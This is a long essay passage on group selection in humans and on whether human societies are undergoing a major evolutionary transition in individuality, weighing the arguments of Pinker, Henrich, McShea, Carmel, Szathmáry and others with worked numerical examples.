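The figure of 0.36 has another meaning too. The variance between the two groups is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is 36 percent of the total variance of 0.25. Population geneticists call this share FST. It is 0 if all groups have the same makeup and 1 if groups differ but everyone within a group is alike. In models of this kind, as Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, explain, FST takes the place of relatedness, and altruism spreads if

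FST > C/B.

The share must therefore exceed 0.1 in this example. If the groups had started with 61 and 39 altruists, the share would have been only about 0.05, and altruists would have declined from 50 to 49.1 percent of the population, even though the more altruistic group would still have outgrown the other.

All this covers a single generation. If the original two groups never mixed, split or changed their customs, altruism would keep rising for a while, until nearly everyone belonged to the first group. It would then decline, because the altruists' share of that group keeps falling. Group selection can maintain altruism only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups.

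### Two descriptions of the same births

Many theorists call kin selection and group selection equivalent because both calculations count the same births and reach the same result. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby is scathing about the term "group selection", but he accepts in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism* (2012) that group selection models are equivalent to one family of kin selection models. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who defends group selection, compares the two methods to coordinate systems, since an engineer can calculate a satellite's orbit from the center of the Earth or from a passing meteor. He adds that the methods are equivalent in many cases but not all, and cites work in which Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues deny the equivalence.

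The equivalence weakens half of Pinker's dilemma. Altruists in the example do worse than their neighbors but better than the average selfish person in the population, so selection does not remove them. Pinker objects that modelers arbitrarily exclude what people gain through their group from their individual fitness. The choice is arbitrary, but including those gains would not change how many altruists are born. Correctly calculated, group selection predicts only as much sacrifice as the differences between groups allow, so it does not predict that people will die for their group as readily as bees do. Evidence that soldiers need threats and pay suggests that genetic selection between human groups was weak, but it does not make the calculation a metaphor.

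Theorists who agree on the numbers can still disagree about causes. Suppose that fast deer leave two offspring and slow deer leave one, whatever herd they live in, and that one of two equal-sized herds is 80 percent fast and the other 20 percent. Price's equation assigns 36 percent of the increase in fast deer to selection between herds, although living in a fast herd doesn't affect how many offspring a deer leaves. The equation is an accounting method that applies to any set of births and, with suitable definitions, to things that aren't alive, such as telephones. Applying it to human societies therefore doesn't by itself show that group selection is a mechanism there rather than a metaphor.

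Comparing similar individuals in different groups is more informative. A slow deer leaves one offspring in either herd, but the number of offspring a selfish person leaves in the worked example depends on the group, with 1.8 in the first and 1.2 in the second.

Tooby thinks the dispute over group selection can be purely about wording. He imagines a lottery in which a one-dollar ticket returns one dollar on average and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen, so four people with a dollar each do better if they pool their money. One could say that selection favors groups that pool or that it favors individuals who join them, and if both sides describe the behavior correctly, they differ only in the name they give it. He finds it odd that supporters of group selection concentrate on the harder cases, in which a trait puts people at a disadvantage within their group. He wrote in 2012 that nobody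 had established a clear example of a human genetic trait that spread in this way.

Henrich replies that two methods can be equivalent and one can still be more useful. In one example, an animal eats half of a large piece of food and can either let a random groupmate eat the rest or leave it to rot. If there is only one group, selection favors waste, because sharing helps only the animal's competitors. If there are many groups, selection will often favor sharing, because groups that waste less do better. Biologists who picture a single group can easily miss this. Henrich also says that thinking in terms of group selection led Samuel Bowles to find out how much groups differed genetically, how far their norms evened out differences in success, and how often they killed each other.

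In the same exchange as Tooby, Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew defend the idea that groups can have functions. Hundreds of genes shape the human pelvis, and genes in one body sometimes conflict, but anatomists still explain the pelvis by its function in walking. Likewise, a termite mound's cooling system makes sense only as serving the colony. Tooby accepts that hives and hunting parties do things that no member could do alone, but he doubts that evolution is arranged in neat levels, with genes inside individuals and individuals inside groups. A person may belong to a family, a hunting party and hundreds of two-person friendships, and these groups can favor incompatible behavior.

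### Groups that grow and groups that have offspring

The choice of accounting method cannot settle whether groups themselves reproduce. Okasha distinguishes two kinds of multilevel selection, MLS1 and MLS2. In MLS1, a group's fitness is the average number of offspring its members leave, while in MLS2 it is the number of new groups the group leaves.

In the worked example, the first group grows from 100 people to 172. That is a success under MLS1, but if the group only gets bigger, it has no offspring under MLS2. If it split into two groups of 86 while the other group stayed whole, it would succeed under both. A group whose members had few children could also divide into many small bands, and it would then succeed only under MLS2.

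MLS2 requires two of the components that Pinker finds missing: copies of the group and a chain of descendant groups. The spread of altruism in the example needs neither, because selection there is measured by the number of altruists. Rome's growth could therefore be a case of MLS1 if people with Roman customs multiplied because those customs benefited their societies. It could be a case of MLS2 only if Rome founded daughter societies, and it is uncertain how often human societies do that.

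This matters more for the idea of a human transition than for the explanation of altruism. Okasha argues that selection must shift from MLS1 to MLS2 during a transition in individuality, because the group itself must come to reproduce.

### Cultural selection without exact copies

Most people who now apply group selection to humans have culture in mind rather than genes, so Pinker's complaint about societies is the more important half of his dilemma. Henrich answers that models of cultural evolution need neither exact copies nor blind variation. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, 19 deal with traits that vary by degree and are never copied exactly, and these models allow any amount of copying error.

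Inheritance can still be stable if people learn from many others. Suppose a hunter who copies one other hunter misjudges the right length for a bow by 6 centimeters on average. A hunter who averages the bows of ten others will be off by only about 2 centimeters, if the errors are independent. Similarly, animal breeders predict how traits will respond to selection without following individual genes, and Henrich points out that their predictions are among the best in biology.

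As for blind variation, supporters readily accept that people invent things on purpose. *In the Light of Evolution* (2010), a volume on the human condition, lists individual learning and creative thinking among the ways people produce new ideas. Some of the earliest models of cultural evolution combined such insight with random error, and Henrich notes that theorists can vary the proportions of the two. People whose own judgment is often wrong may do better by copying whoever is successful.

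Some of the earliest models of cultural evolution combined insight with random error, and Henrich notes that theorists can vary the proportions. When people's own judgment is often wrong, they may do better by copying whoever is successful.

This reply shows that selection can act on deliberate inventions, but not how much of the resulting design comes from selection. Suppose ten cities try ten different tax laws. If nobody can tell in advance which law will work, and the city with the best one grows while the others shrink or imitate it, the design that spreads comes mostly from selection. If an adviser who already knows the best law gives it to all ten cities at the start, selection contributes nothing to the design.

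In *Human Cooperation is a Complex Problem with Many Possible Solutions*, Richerson (2013) suggests that real advisers are seldom that wise. People usually change institutions a little at a time, and attempts to design them from above often fail. He observes that even revolutionary governments drift back toward tradition, and that China's communist rulers promote their country abroad through institutes named after Confucius, not Mao. These examples are suggestive, but they do not show how much foresight contributes.

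Richerson also responds to the objection about Rome's missing descendants, arguing that Roman law left many, although the empire did not. He attributes the success of the Roman Republic partly to its legal system. The empire kept that system, including in the Greek-speaking East, and the Catholic Church preserved it in the West after the western empire fell. Medieval kings drew on it for their own codes, and Islamic law apparently absorbed parts of it.

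That reply works well for laws but less well for societies. Roman law descended through a church and through foreign courts that borrowed what they found useful, not from a parent society to its daughter societies. It is also hard to say whether it spread because it made societies stronger or because it was already written down when kings needed laws.

Deciding what counts as a copy is also a problem. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, describe a man who sings a line from a song while another tries to copy him. They ask whether the second singer must reproduce the melody, the key, the words or the emotion. Culture lacks the natural unit that genetics has for such comparisons, so researchers who measure the accuracy of copying in different ways can get incomparable results. A king who adopted Roman rules on contracts but not on marriage raises the same difficulty.

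Pinker could accept all of this and still ask what it adds to history. Henrich's best answer is Peter Turchin's work, which uses models of competition between societies to predict when and where empires will arise, then checks the predictions against historical data. Unlike a story told after the event, these models can fail this test. The answer is convincing to the extent that they predict better than explanations that leave out selection, such as differences in geography.

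### How much neighboring groups differ

Even a sound mechanism has little effect if groups are nearly alike. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighboring countries. They measured culture by people's answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about attitudes and beliefs. They also put the condition for the spread of altruism in a convenient form:

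group's gain / altruist's loss > (1 − FST)/FST.

In the worked example, a group's average fitness rises by 0.9 if its members change from all selfish to all altruistic, and an altruist has 0.1 fewer offspring than a selfish groupmate, so the ratio of these two numbers is 9. The table shows how large this ratio would have to be at different values of FST. The two medians come from Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, which reports the ratios that Bell and his coauthors' data require.

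| Groups compared | Share of variance between groups (FST) | Ratio of gain to loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The two groups in the worked example | 36% | 1.8 |
| Genes of ancestral groups, as assumed by Bowles | 7.6% | 12 |
| Culture of neighboring countries, median | About 6.6% | 14 |
| Genes of neighboring countries, median | About 0.3% | 311 |

The genetic median supports Pinker's skepticism about a gene for suicide attacks. Such a gene could spread only if each attack left the group with a net gain of more than 311 children for every child the attacker gave up. Culture leaves far more room for selection, but altruism still does not spread easily. With a ratio of 9, the altruists in the worked example would decline even if their groups differed as much as the cultures of typical neighboring countries.

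Conquest, like migration, can erase genetic differences between groups but leave cultural ones intact, if the defeated people adopt the victors' customs. In a passage quoted in MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009), Bell and his coauthors conclude that selection on culture can be strongest where genetic selection between groups is weakest. Khan illustrates the contrast with Swedish and Finnish actresses, whom most people would struggle to sort by country from photographs but could sort easily by name.

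The figures describe modern countries, and Bell and his coauthors acknowledge that ancestral groups may have differed more genetically, because chance changes the makeup of small populations faster. Bowles's figure of 7.6 percent would give genes about as much scope as culture. Bell and his coauthors doubt that living populations support a figure that high, and *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* mentions criticism that the figure is inflated.

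Later research has generally confirmed that cultural differences between groups are about ten times as large as genetic ones. One team compared the United States and China with other countries and found cultural FST values of 0.10 to 0.20, though differences within a single country reached 0.12. Other researchers measured differences in folk songs and versions of a folktale. These differences show that groups can stay culturally distinct, but a distinctive song may not help a group compete. The condition for altruism depends on how much groups differ in the altruistic behavior itself.

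Henrich cites evidence that comes closer to this. Coren Apicella and her collaborators measured willingness to cooperate in 17 camps of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. According to Henrich, it varied far more between camps than within them, the opposite of what the models of the 1970s had led biologists to expect. Selection could act on that variation, but the finding does not show that cooperative camps outgrew the others. Like-minded people may have chosen to live together.

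Some of the sharpest recent criticism comes from Bell himself. Beheim and Bell point out that the usual condition assumes an altruist loses the same amount however many other altruists there are. But in much of social life, the best choice depends on what others do. Whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia, need a harpooner, a helmsman and a blacksmith, and a village of only harpooners would catch few whales. Where people benefit from being different from one another, large differences between groups can keep useful partners apart and slow the spread of behavior that is good for everyone.

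Large cultural differences between groups can also hinder group selection when people benefit from all doing the same thing. A group united behind an inferior rule may keep it because anyone who switches alone does worse. In a more mixed group, enough people may already follow the better rule for it to spread. Beheim and Bell therefore conclude that there is no single relationship between cultural differences and the strength of selection for behavior that benefits groups. A high FST supports the case for group selection only if researchers also know what kind of interaction they are studying.

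The boundaries between groups may not even be clear. Nichols and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way of telling cultural groups apart. If customs change gradually with distance, as dialects often do, a survey will find differences between two countries even if no cultural boundary separates them. People also belong to several groups at once, but in the model that Beheim and Bell analyze, each person belongs to exactly one.

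### When the charge of metaphor holds

The charge that group selection is only a metaphor does not hold against genetic group selection, because the worked example involves actual births. The better objection is that genetic differences between large human societies are usually too small for this process to have much effect. Whether the charge holds against cultural group selection depends on what the groups' success consists of.

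Suppose again that Turkana communities with more willing fighters did better than others. If they only won more battles and captured more cattle, then "selection" is a metaphor, and Pinker is right that "history" would serve equally well. But selection between groups literally occurred if a larger share of people came to follow these communities' rules about fighting because the rules helped the communities raise more children, absorb defeated neighbors or attract imitators. This is true even if an elder designed the rules and nobody copied them exactly.

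Neither outcome would make a Turkana community an evolutionary individual. Pinker's charge applies to people who call a whole society a product of natural selection in that stronger sense, unless they can identify its parent and offspring societies.

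## How humans compare with cells, insect colonies and other accepted cases

West and colleagues compare human societies with groups that have completed a major transition. In their table, humans fail both conditions for a transition, mutual dependence and negligible conflict. The only other single-species groups in the table that fail both are slime molds, films of the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, and vertebrates that raise their young cooperatively, such as the superb fairy-wren. Social aphids and *Melipona* bees each meet one condition, so by this standard they are closer to a transition than humans are.

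That verdict is surprising for a species that builds cities, and West and colleagues say little about humans to defend it. Its best support is a pattern they found in the accepted cases.

### One founder or many families

All lineages with permanent bodies, including animals, fungi, green plants, and red and brown algae, form those bodies as clones. Cells that gather from different places, as slime mold cells do, have only ever formed bodies they can also live without. This is true even when the gathered cells are very closely related.

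Insect worker castes likewise evolved only in families with lifelong monogamy or asexual reproduction. In some species queens now mate with several males, but this evolved after the worker caste had become permanent. Females of many cooperatively breeding birds and mammals take several mates, and none of these species has made the transition. Bodies and insect colonies thus both go back to very small beginnings, either a single cell or a female with one mate.

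Most human marriages join one man and one woman. According to *Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans*, about 17 percent of human societies enforce monogamy by law. About 80 percent have both monogamous and polygynous unions, but most unions in those societies are also monogamous. Unlike these insect colonies, however, a human group is not the offspring of one couple. Among hunter-gatherers, several families form a band of 35 to 80 people, and bands form larger groups.

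Suppose two unrelated couples camp together, each faithful for life, and one couple has a grown daughter. She has no genetic reason to prefer having children to raising her full siblings. But suppose the food she gathers could keep alive either two of her siblings or three of the neighbors' children. Saving the neighbors' children would help the camp more, but it would bring her no genetic benefit, while saving her siblings would bring a benefit of 2 × 1/2 = 1. Selection therefore favors the choice that is worse for the camp. Lifelong monogamy removes this conflict within a family but not between families.

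Real camps contain many such neighbors. Among the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of central Africa, couples may live with either spouse's relatives. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* explains that this leaves the households in a camp with low relatedness to each other. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* points out that in most mammals that live in groups, cooperation is most developed where relatedness is high. Humans cooperate intensively without high relatedness, which is remarkable, but if other species are a guide, their low relatedness also makes them unlikely candidates for a transition.

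The pattern has exceptions when different species combine. The ancestors of mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy, were bacteria that lived inside an unrelated host. Szathmáry distinguishes such unions of unlike partners from unions of relatives, and he thinks the human transition mixes features of both. A supporter could therefore argue that unrelated people might merge as unrelated microbes did.

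The microbes' interests probably aligned because of how they reproduced. A bacterium that passes only from a host cell to that cell's daughters can multiply only if its host does. Human neighbors' lines of descent are not tied together in this way. Their children can marry into different bands, and one family can flourish while the other dies out.

The pattern is also stronger evidence when there are more failed cases. By Szathmáry's count, bodies formed from scattered cells evolved only four times, so chance might partly explain why they never led further. The many cooperative birds and mammals with mixed parentage make chance a less likely explanation.

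### Societies with blurred boundaries

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) compares human societies with complex cells, animal bodies and highly integrated colonies, including those of ants and bryozoans (tiny sea animals that live joined together). He writes that to a biologist who knows these earlier cases, humans don't seem to be "even on the same road". He calls his judgments "impressionistic" because nobody has collected the data that would test them, and he doesn't claim to prove that no human transition has happened.

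McShea defines an entity as a set of parts with many connections to each other and fewer to anything outside. A clique at a party is an entity while its members talk among themselves, and it dissolves as they start talking to other guests. Selection can turn a group into an individual only if the group is separate enough for selection to act on it.

Modern people belong to many overlapping groups. In McShea's example, one person might belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department, a county school board and Costco. Families span villages, and trade associations span countries. The ties within such groups are often weak. McShea looks at his neighborhood's mailing list about once a week, and his main professional association meets once a year. In a body, by contrast, organelles sit inside cells and cells inside organs, often behind a membrane. Even an army's hierarchy is only one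 of command, since sergeants take orders from captains but are not parts of them.

This argument is stronger against some groups than others. A person's tennis club, department and school board may all lie within one country, and belonging to all three doesn't make that country less distinct. Suppose someone has 100 interactions a week, 95 of them with compatriots but no more than 20 with members of any one club, firm or family. The country might then be a fairly distinct entity even if the smaller groups were not. McShea expects some surprises of this kind. He suggests that researchers map who interacts with whom and compare the maps with similar ones for cells in a body.

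Carmel, who thinks a transition is under way, concedes that human society does not fit the usual picture of one larger entity enclosing its parts, because a person can have ties to several entities at once, some of which are not nested within one another.

Another possible reply is that interaction is the wrong test. *What is a society* argues that a society is an identity group, whose members share a sense of who belongs. People recognize fellow members by markers such as gestures, rituals and dress, so they don't need to know each other personally. On this view, a shopkeeper who sells mostly to foreigners still belongs to her own society. Shared identity thus explains how a boundary can last even though people cross it every day. But the boundary matters for selection only if people's prospects depend on which side they are on, as they do when a state drafts its citizens for war.

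The accumulation of culture, which supporters of a human transition emphasize, may even have required porous groups. *The Creative Neurons* describes how lasting bonds between spouses, siblings and in-laws help culture accumulate by connecting people who live in different groups. If so, some of the ties that helped build human culture also kept human groups from closing.

### Groups that people join and leave

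Szathmáry keeps human societies with language on his list of major transitions, but he agrees with the skeptics about the biology. He thinks families and local groups don't resemble beehives or termite mounds and are "too transitory" in structure for a major transition "in a purely biological sense".

Turnover matters because it soon spreads a successful band's descendants among its rivals. In a hypothetical band where one member in ten left each year, only about 12 percent of the children born there would still be members at age 20. Any cooperative tendencies they had inherited would mostly benefit other bands.

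Szathmáry instead finds the human transition in culture. Laws, languages and traditions can hold a group together as people come and go, and can make it prosper or decline. He says that certain human groups are, in some sense, more advanced than beehives. His disagreement with West and colleagues is smaller than their lists suggest, since all of them deny that humans have become parts of a larger organism in the way that cells and termites have.

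Psychology offers the best evidence that people can act like members of a superorganism. In *The Superorganism Account of Human Sociality*, Kesebir (2011) concludes that humans can "partly and flexibly" display a superorganism's properties. In a later talk, *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, Kesebir (2019) listed five such properties: members communicate, act as a unit, differ little in what they inherit, share a common fate, and have ways to settle conflicts in the group's favor.

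Kesebir's examples also show how quickly these properties come and go. US President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 percent in September 2001, after the terrorist attacks. Kesebir thinks threats bring out people's capacity to act as a superorganism, while peace and plenty relax it. In an experiment on conformity, psychology students went along with other psychology students 58 percent of the time but with students of ancient history only 8 percent of the time. Liver cells cooperate without an outside threat, and their cooperation doesn't depend on identifying with a group.

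Two of the five properties fit humans poorly in their biological form. Kesebir acknowledges that members of human groups are less related than ants or bees in a colony, because people often migrate and marry outsiders, and that their reproductive interests overlap little. But culture makes members alike in other ways, and monogamy and food sharing reduce the differences in how well they do. According to Waring and Wood, Kesebir considers the comparison with a superorganism imperfect because human groups are fluid and each person has several group identities. The psychological evidence is therefore compatible with McShea's doubts, since it shows that people are good at forming close-knit groups but can shift from one to another, such as from a nation to a football club.

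### Specialists who can change jobs

Biologists often treat division of labor as a sign of how far a transition has gone. A mammal has hundreds of cell types and a sponge has about six, so the mammal counts as the more integrated individual. Similarly, *Atta* ants, with four castes, rank above *Amblyopone* ants, which have none. Humans seem to be far ahead by this measure, since the American list Carmel cites has more than 5,000 occupations.

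McShea thinks the important question is how firmly members are committed to their roles. In the most integrated colonies, animals take on a role early, keep it for life, and often develop a body that suits it. In less integrated ones, they change tasks as they mature. A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, but a fireman occasionally becomes a piano player, and administrators seem to move easily between very different jobs. Jockeys tend to be small and basketball players tall, but that is because the jobs attract people with those bodies. Hunter-gatherers often seem able to do nearly everything their society requires.

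Carmel agrees that human specialization is usually reversible, but he considers it very different from a society in which everyone does everything. Both descriptions can be correct, because a society could have 5,000 occupations but only one caste. The number of occupations measures how finely a society divides its work, and the number of castes measures how far its members have become different kinds of creature. McShea adds that flexible specialization may be better than the permanent kind, though it is not what the accepted transitions produced.

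The most important specialization in those transitions is between members that reproduce and members that do not. McShea draws on a model by the paleontologist Carl Simpson to explain why. If a colony founds a new one by splitting off many of its members, some of them will probably be defective. Suppose one cell in 100 is defective. A founding group of 100 random cells has about a 37 percent chance of being free of defects, whereas a single founding cell has a 99 percent chance. A small set of dedicated reproducers therefore makes it easier to found healthy colonies, and the other members can then specialize in other tasks.

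Simpson found this pattern across thousands of species. Coral colonies have no specialized reproducers and almost no division of labor. Bryozoan colonies have specialized reproducers as well as members that specialize in feeding or defense.

Human reproduction is also uneven, since only women bear children, and only within a span of about 30 years. But McShea notes that women can often do most other work while pregnant or raising children, and that in many societies men invest heavily in their offspring. Almost any small group of people could found a new society. If half of all adults are women, five adults picked at random will include both sexes about 94 percent of the time, whereas five bees picked at random from a hive would almost never include the queen.

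Szathmáry sees a weak version of an insect caste in grandmothers, who no longer reproduce but help to raise their grandchildren and pass on what they know. In one model he cites, fertile women could gather food more efficiently while their mothers looked after the children. Unlike most honeybee workers, however, grandmothers have had children of their own. They also change tasks with age, which is similar to the pattern in McShea's less integrated colonies.

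Humans have no sterile caste, but that does not by itself rule out a major transition, since West and colleagues do not require one. Szathmáry points out that a lichen has no reproductive division of labor between its partners either. A fungus cannot give birth to an alga, so both must keep reproducing. This reason does not apply to human societies, because the children of one couple can grow up to fill any role.

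McShea has also proposed a scale for partial cases. The green alga *Gonium* reaches the first step because its cells stay together. Its relative *Volvox* reaches the second because it has two types of cell, and the third because some of its cells form an outer shell, a part larger than a cell but smaller than the whole. Human groups have no physical castes, so they would apparently rank no higher than *Gonium*. A scale that counted learned roles would rank them much higher, and McShea accepts that other scales are possible.

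### Lost parts

McShea's third comparison is about how the members of a group change once the group does things for them. A single-celled organism living alone has to feed, move, defend itself and reproduce. The plankton *Pedinella*, for instance, has tentacles, two kinds of flagellum for swimming, and compartments for digesting food and pumping out water. A skin cell mainly has to hold on to its neighbors, because blood brings its food, the body moves it, and other cells handle reproduction. So cells in complex bodies have fewer parts than free-living ones.

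McShea calls this loss a complexity drain, and it also occurred at other levels. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost many of their genes, and the workers of some social insects have no ovaries. West and colleagues describe similar losses in partnerships between species, such as worms that can no longer excrete their own waste because bacteria do it for them.

Human anatomy shows nothing so dramatic. McShea thinks human brains probably shrank somewhat over the last few thousand years, which might mean that people have lost some abilities, but he considers the evidence inconclusive. People have surely gained abilities too.

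The absence of a drain is stronger evidence against a completed transition than against a recent one. Farming is only a few hundred generations old, which leaves little time for organs to disappear. McShea says that he is comparing humans with completed cases and does not address the possibility of an unfinished transition. Waring and Wood predict that harmful genetic traits will accumulate, which would in effect be a drain. If later generations depended on surgery to give birth, for example, this part of McShea's case would weaken.

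### Needing others to survive and needing them to reproduce

The two sides seem to disagree most sharply on a factual question, whether people depend on one another. Carmel thinks people have been almost completely inseparable from society since the first city-states. West and colleagues find no mutual dependence among humans. McShea adds that people are physically capable of surviving alone in the wild, which, as far as anyone knows, none of our cells can do.

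Carmel points out that even offshoots of a society usually keep in touch with it, as Greek colonies in the Mediterranean did. He gives the settlement of Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, by a small group of Polynesian farmers as a rare example of complete separation. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that dependence on others' knowledge goes back to foragers whose culture had grown too large for one person to master. This casts doubt on McShea's assumption that each forager could do nearly everything.

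Carmel's definition of inseparability covers reproducing as well as surviving. But he says people who leave cannot raise families in isolation because they don't know how to make everything they need to stay alive. West and colleagues ask whether members have lost the ability to reproduce outside a particular group. A queen of the higher termites cannot raise young without her workers, and the workers cannot produce young at all.

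The two tests give different results when a group breaks up or a member moves to another group. A clerk who left the Mesopotamian city of Uruk for another city could find work, marry and have children there. She would still depend on farmers and potters, but not on those of Uruk. West and colleagues do not count such general dependence, which they liken to a lion's need for zebras. States have also collapsed many times while their former subjects went on having children.

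In the accepted cases, members that depend on the group to survive usually depend on it to reproduce as well. *Molecular patterns and processes in evolving sociality* describes the last stage of insect social evolution, in one well-known scheme, as the point at which members can no longer live alone. A biologist who studies termites has little reason to distinguish this from being unable to reproduce alone. Most humans, by contrast, now depend on strangers for food and water, but any fertile couple can have children in whatever society they live in.

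Human parents need help raising children. In Agta and BaYaka camps, children's siblings and unrelated campmates are among the people most involved with them. Adults of reproductive age account for about half of the campmates' involvement. Among the Agta, reciprocity best predicts who helps with unrelated children. Parents thus depend on one another, but each couple still has its own offspring, unlike honeybee workers, which raise their queen's.

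This difference weakens Carmel's suggestion that selection shifts to the society once people cannot leave it. Suppose two potters cannot leave Uruk, and one raises six children while the other raises two. Both would suffer if the city fell, but selection can still favor whatever made the first potter's family larger. People who depend on their society to survive have a strong interest in its success, but the society would also have to control who reproduces before its success became their only way to leave descendants.

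### Whether a cultural transition would leave the same marks

Carmel, Waring and Wood can reply that all these comparisons are based on signs of genetic evolution, whereas the transition they describe is cultural. If they are right, low relatedness and intact ovaries are weak evidence on whether a cultural transition is under way. West and colleagues leave open how cultural evolution affects whether human groups can act as individuals.

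McShea anticipated this reply. He thinks the kind of inheritance makes no difference, because selection can turn a group into an individual whether its members pass on genes or customs. Cultural inheritance still requires a distinct group for selection to act on. If selection on societies were strong, he would also expect it to tie people more closely to their roles and remove abilities they no longer needed. A country whose citizens can emigrate, retrain and join foreign churches does not fit that expectation well.

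His answer on lost abilities, though, could help supporters. McShea expects a complexity drain to remove behaviors as well as organs, and many city dwellers have lost skills that every forager needed, such as tracking animals or making fire without matches. But they have also learned to read, drive and type. Researchers would have to count the skills of people in different societies to see whether there has been a net loss, and McShea thinks such a count is feasible.

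He concludes that either humans have not gone far toward becoming parts of a larger individual, or they have gone far, but by a very different route from cells and insects, in which case his reasons may not apply. He then asks whether the same name should cover both routes. Carmel similarly writes that human history's differences from biological transitions cast doubt on describing it as one.

Calling the change in human societies a major transition affects what one can reasonably predict. Carmel expects societies to tighten their control over people partly because bodies and insect colonies gained control over their members. If human societies are changing for different reasons, this precedent is poor evidence for his prediction.

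## Whether societies reproduce in the way selection requires

Bodies and insect colonies evolved control over their members because bodies and colonies with better control left more offspring. An animal whose cells stopped dividing at the right time was less likely to die of cancer before it bred, and its young inherited this trait. This explanation works only for things that reproduce, and Nejad Kourki argues that human societies seldom do.

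The argument has four steps:

1. The theory of transitions in individuality explains new individuals by natural selection among groups. Groups with less internal conflict leave more daughter groups, which inherit whatever reduced the conflict, and over many generations the groups come to resemble organisms.
2. Selection can do this only in a population of groups that reproduce as wholes.
3. Human societies seldom reproduce as wholes.
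4. The theory therefore does not explain how human societies became integrated, however much they resemble organisms.

The first two steps describe how biologists explain the accepted cases. The third is a factual claim about history and one of McShea's four reasons for doubting a human transition.

### Persistence, growth and reproduction

McShea relies on a distinction that the biologist Leigh Van Valen drew in 1976 between three modes of selection:

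- **Persistence:** the fitter individual simply lasts longer. A protist, or single-celled organism such as an amoeba, may be able to seal itself in a cyst for long periods and so outlast its competitors.
- **Growth:** the fitter individual gets bigger faster. An aspen spreads over a hillside by sending up new stems from its roots, and a fast-spreading variant will replace its neighbors even if none of them produces seeds.
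- **Reproduction:** the fitter individual leaves more surviving offspring, and its descendants replace those of others.

Selection acts on every organism through reproduction, growth and persistence at once, but biologists credit reproduction with building complex adaptations, from blood circulation to the social organization of colonies. According to McShea, this is because reproduction tests many variants in parallel, while growth and persistence test them one after another.

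Suppose one change in 1,000 is useful and each individual undergoes one change per generation. A population of 1,000 will then produce one useful change per generation on average. If its carriers leave twice as many offspring as the others, about half the population will have it after ten generations. By then, other useful changes will have appeared in other individuals, and sex can combine them in a single descendant. A single individual that grows without reproducing would wait 1,000 generations on average for its first useful change. It would also have to survive every harmful change, whereas a population loses harmful changes when their carriers die.

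A real aspen does somewhat better than this because each of its many stems can mutate. But a useful mutation spreads only as fast as the stem carrying it can grow.

McShea accepts that societies sometimes reproduce. Some split in two, and Western states founded colonies around the world. But he thinks most societies never produced a daughter society, and selection among them was too slow and weak to turn them into highly integrated individuals. To test this, researchers would need to measure the rates at which societies reproduce, grow and die out, and compare them with the rates for organisms that went through a transition.

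Growth can increase reproduction, since a larger plant may produce more seeds. Nejad Kourki replies that growth and reproduction are largely separate in human societies. An empire that doubles its territory does not usually found twice as many empires. Pinker made the same objection about Rome.

A supporter could object that Nejad Kourki expects the end result of a transition to be present at its beginning. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* forms clumps under stress. Cells come and go in some of these clumps, which don't reproduce in a regular way either, yet biologists use them to study how bodies began. The absence of reproduction therefore shows that human societies have not completed a transition, but it doesn't rule out that they could begin one.

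The difference in numbers still favors the skeptics. A pond can hold an enormous number of clumps of cells, so selection has many chances to favor those that divide more reliably. The world has about 200 countries, and a country can last for centuries without dividing.

### Loosening the requirement

Supporters could also drop the requirement that groups reproduce and say that a new individual emerges whenever people acquire traits that hold a group together. Nejad Kourki thinks this would remove what makes the theory useful, because reproduction is what gives a group fitness and allows it to accumulate adaptations.

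A monastery and a multinational company both have specialized roles, rules and penalties. If these features were enough to make a group a new evolutionary individual, both would qualify, but calling them individuals would not explain where their rules came from. A theory that covers every well-organized group also could not be used to distinguish an evolutionary transition from ordinary institutional change.

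Nejad Kourki also thinks a loose version of the theory could do harm. Carmel predicts that societies will tighten their control over their members as the transition advances. Herbert Spencer and others already argued in the 19th century that people lose freedom as societies become more complex. If people believe this loss is natural and inevitable, they may stop resisting it, and rulers may use the belief to justify injustice.

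The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow dispute the connection between complexity and control. They argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were sophisticated without being tightly controlled from above. Birch and Buskell (2022), in *How we got stuck*, describe another of their examples. During buffalo hunts, the Lakota of North America appointed warriors as police, who punished secret hunting. In winter the Lakota lived in smaller groups without such police.

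Carmel expects control to decline suddenly, after a collapse such as a conquest, but the Lakota gave up much of their control every year without a collapse. However, the Lakota were a hunting people and may not be a good guide to modern states. The fact that a prediction could be misused is also not evidence that it is false. Nejad Kourki accepts that only evidence can settle the matter and asks for a high standard of proof.

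### Forager bands and language groups

The philosopher Kim Sterelny came to a similar conclusion about foragers in *Cultural Evolution, Niche Construction, and Ecological Inheritance* (2024), which Nejad Kourki uses to support the argument. Sterelny considers two candidates for the groups of foragers that could have competed in the way selection requires.

One candidate for the unit of selection is the band, but individuals and families move between bands so often that there is little variation between neighboring bands for selection to act on. Another is the group of people who share a language and customs. These groups differ more from each other, but Sterelny thinks they do not act as units.

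He also thinks groups turned over too slowly. A forager community had contact with only a few others. If six neighboring communities each lasted 200 years on average, one would die out about every 33 years, so selection could rarely favor one community's customs over another's. Yet foragers adapted quickly to new places. Sterelny (2023) writes that cultural adaptation "comes first and comes quickly", and gives the settlement of Sahul, the Ice Age continent that included Australia and New Guinea, as an example.

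Supporters could argue that the process is faster by counting population growth and the arrival of newcomers as success for a group. Sterelny classes such gains as growth rather than reproduction, since "large trees are not thereby fitter for having more cells".

Some evidence counts against his description of both kinds of group. The Hadza camps that Coren Apicella studied differed considerably in how willing people were to cooperate, although this does not show that cooperative camps give rise to more camps. The Turkana follow rules of war that benefit their whole people, but they raid in parties of several hundred, not as a single unit.

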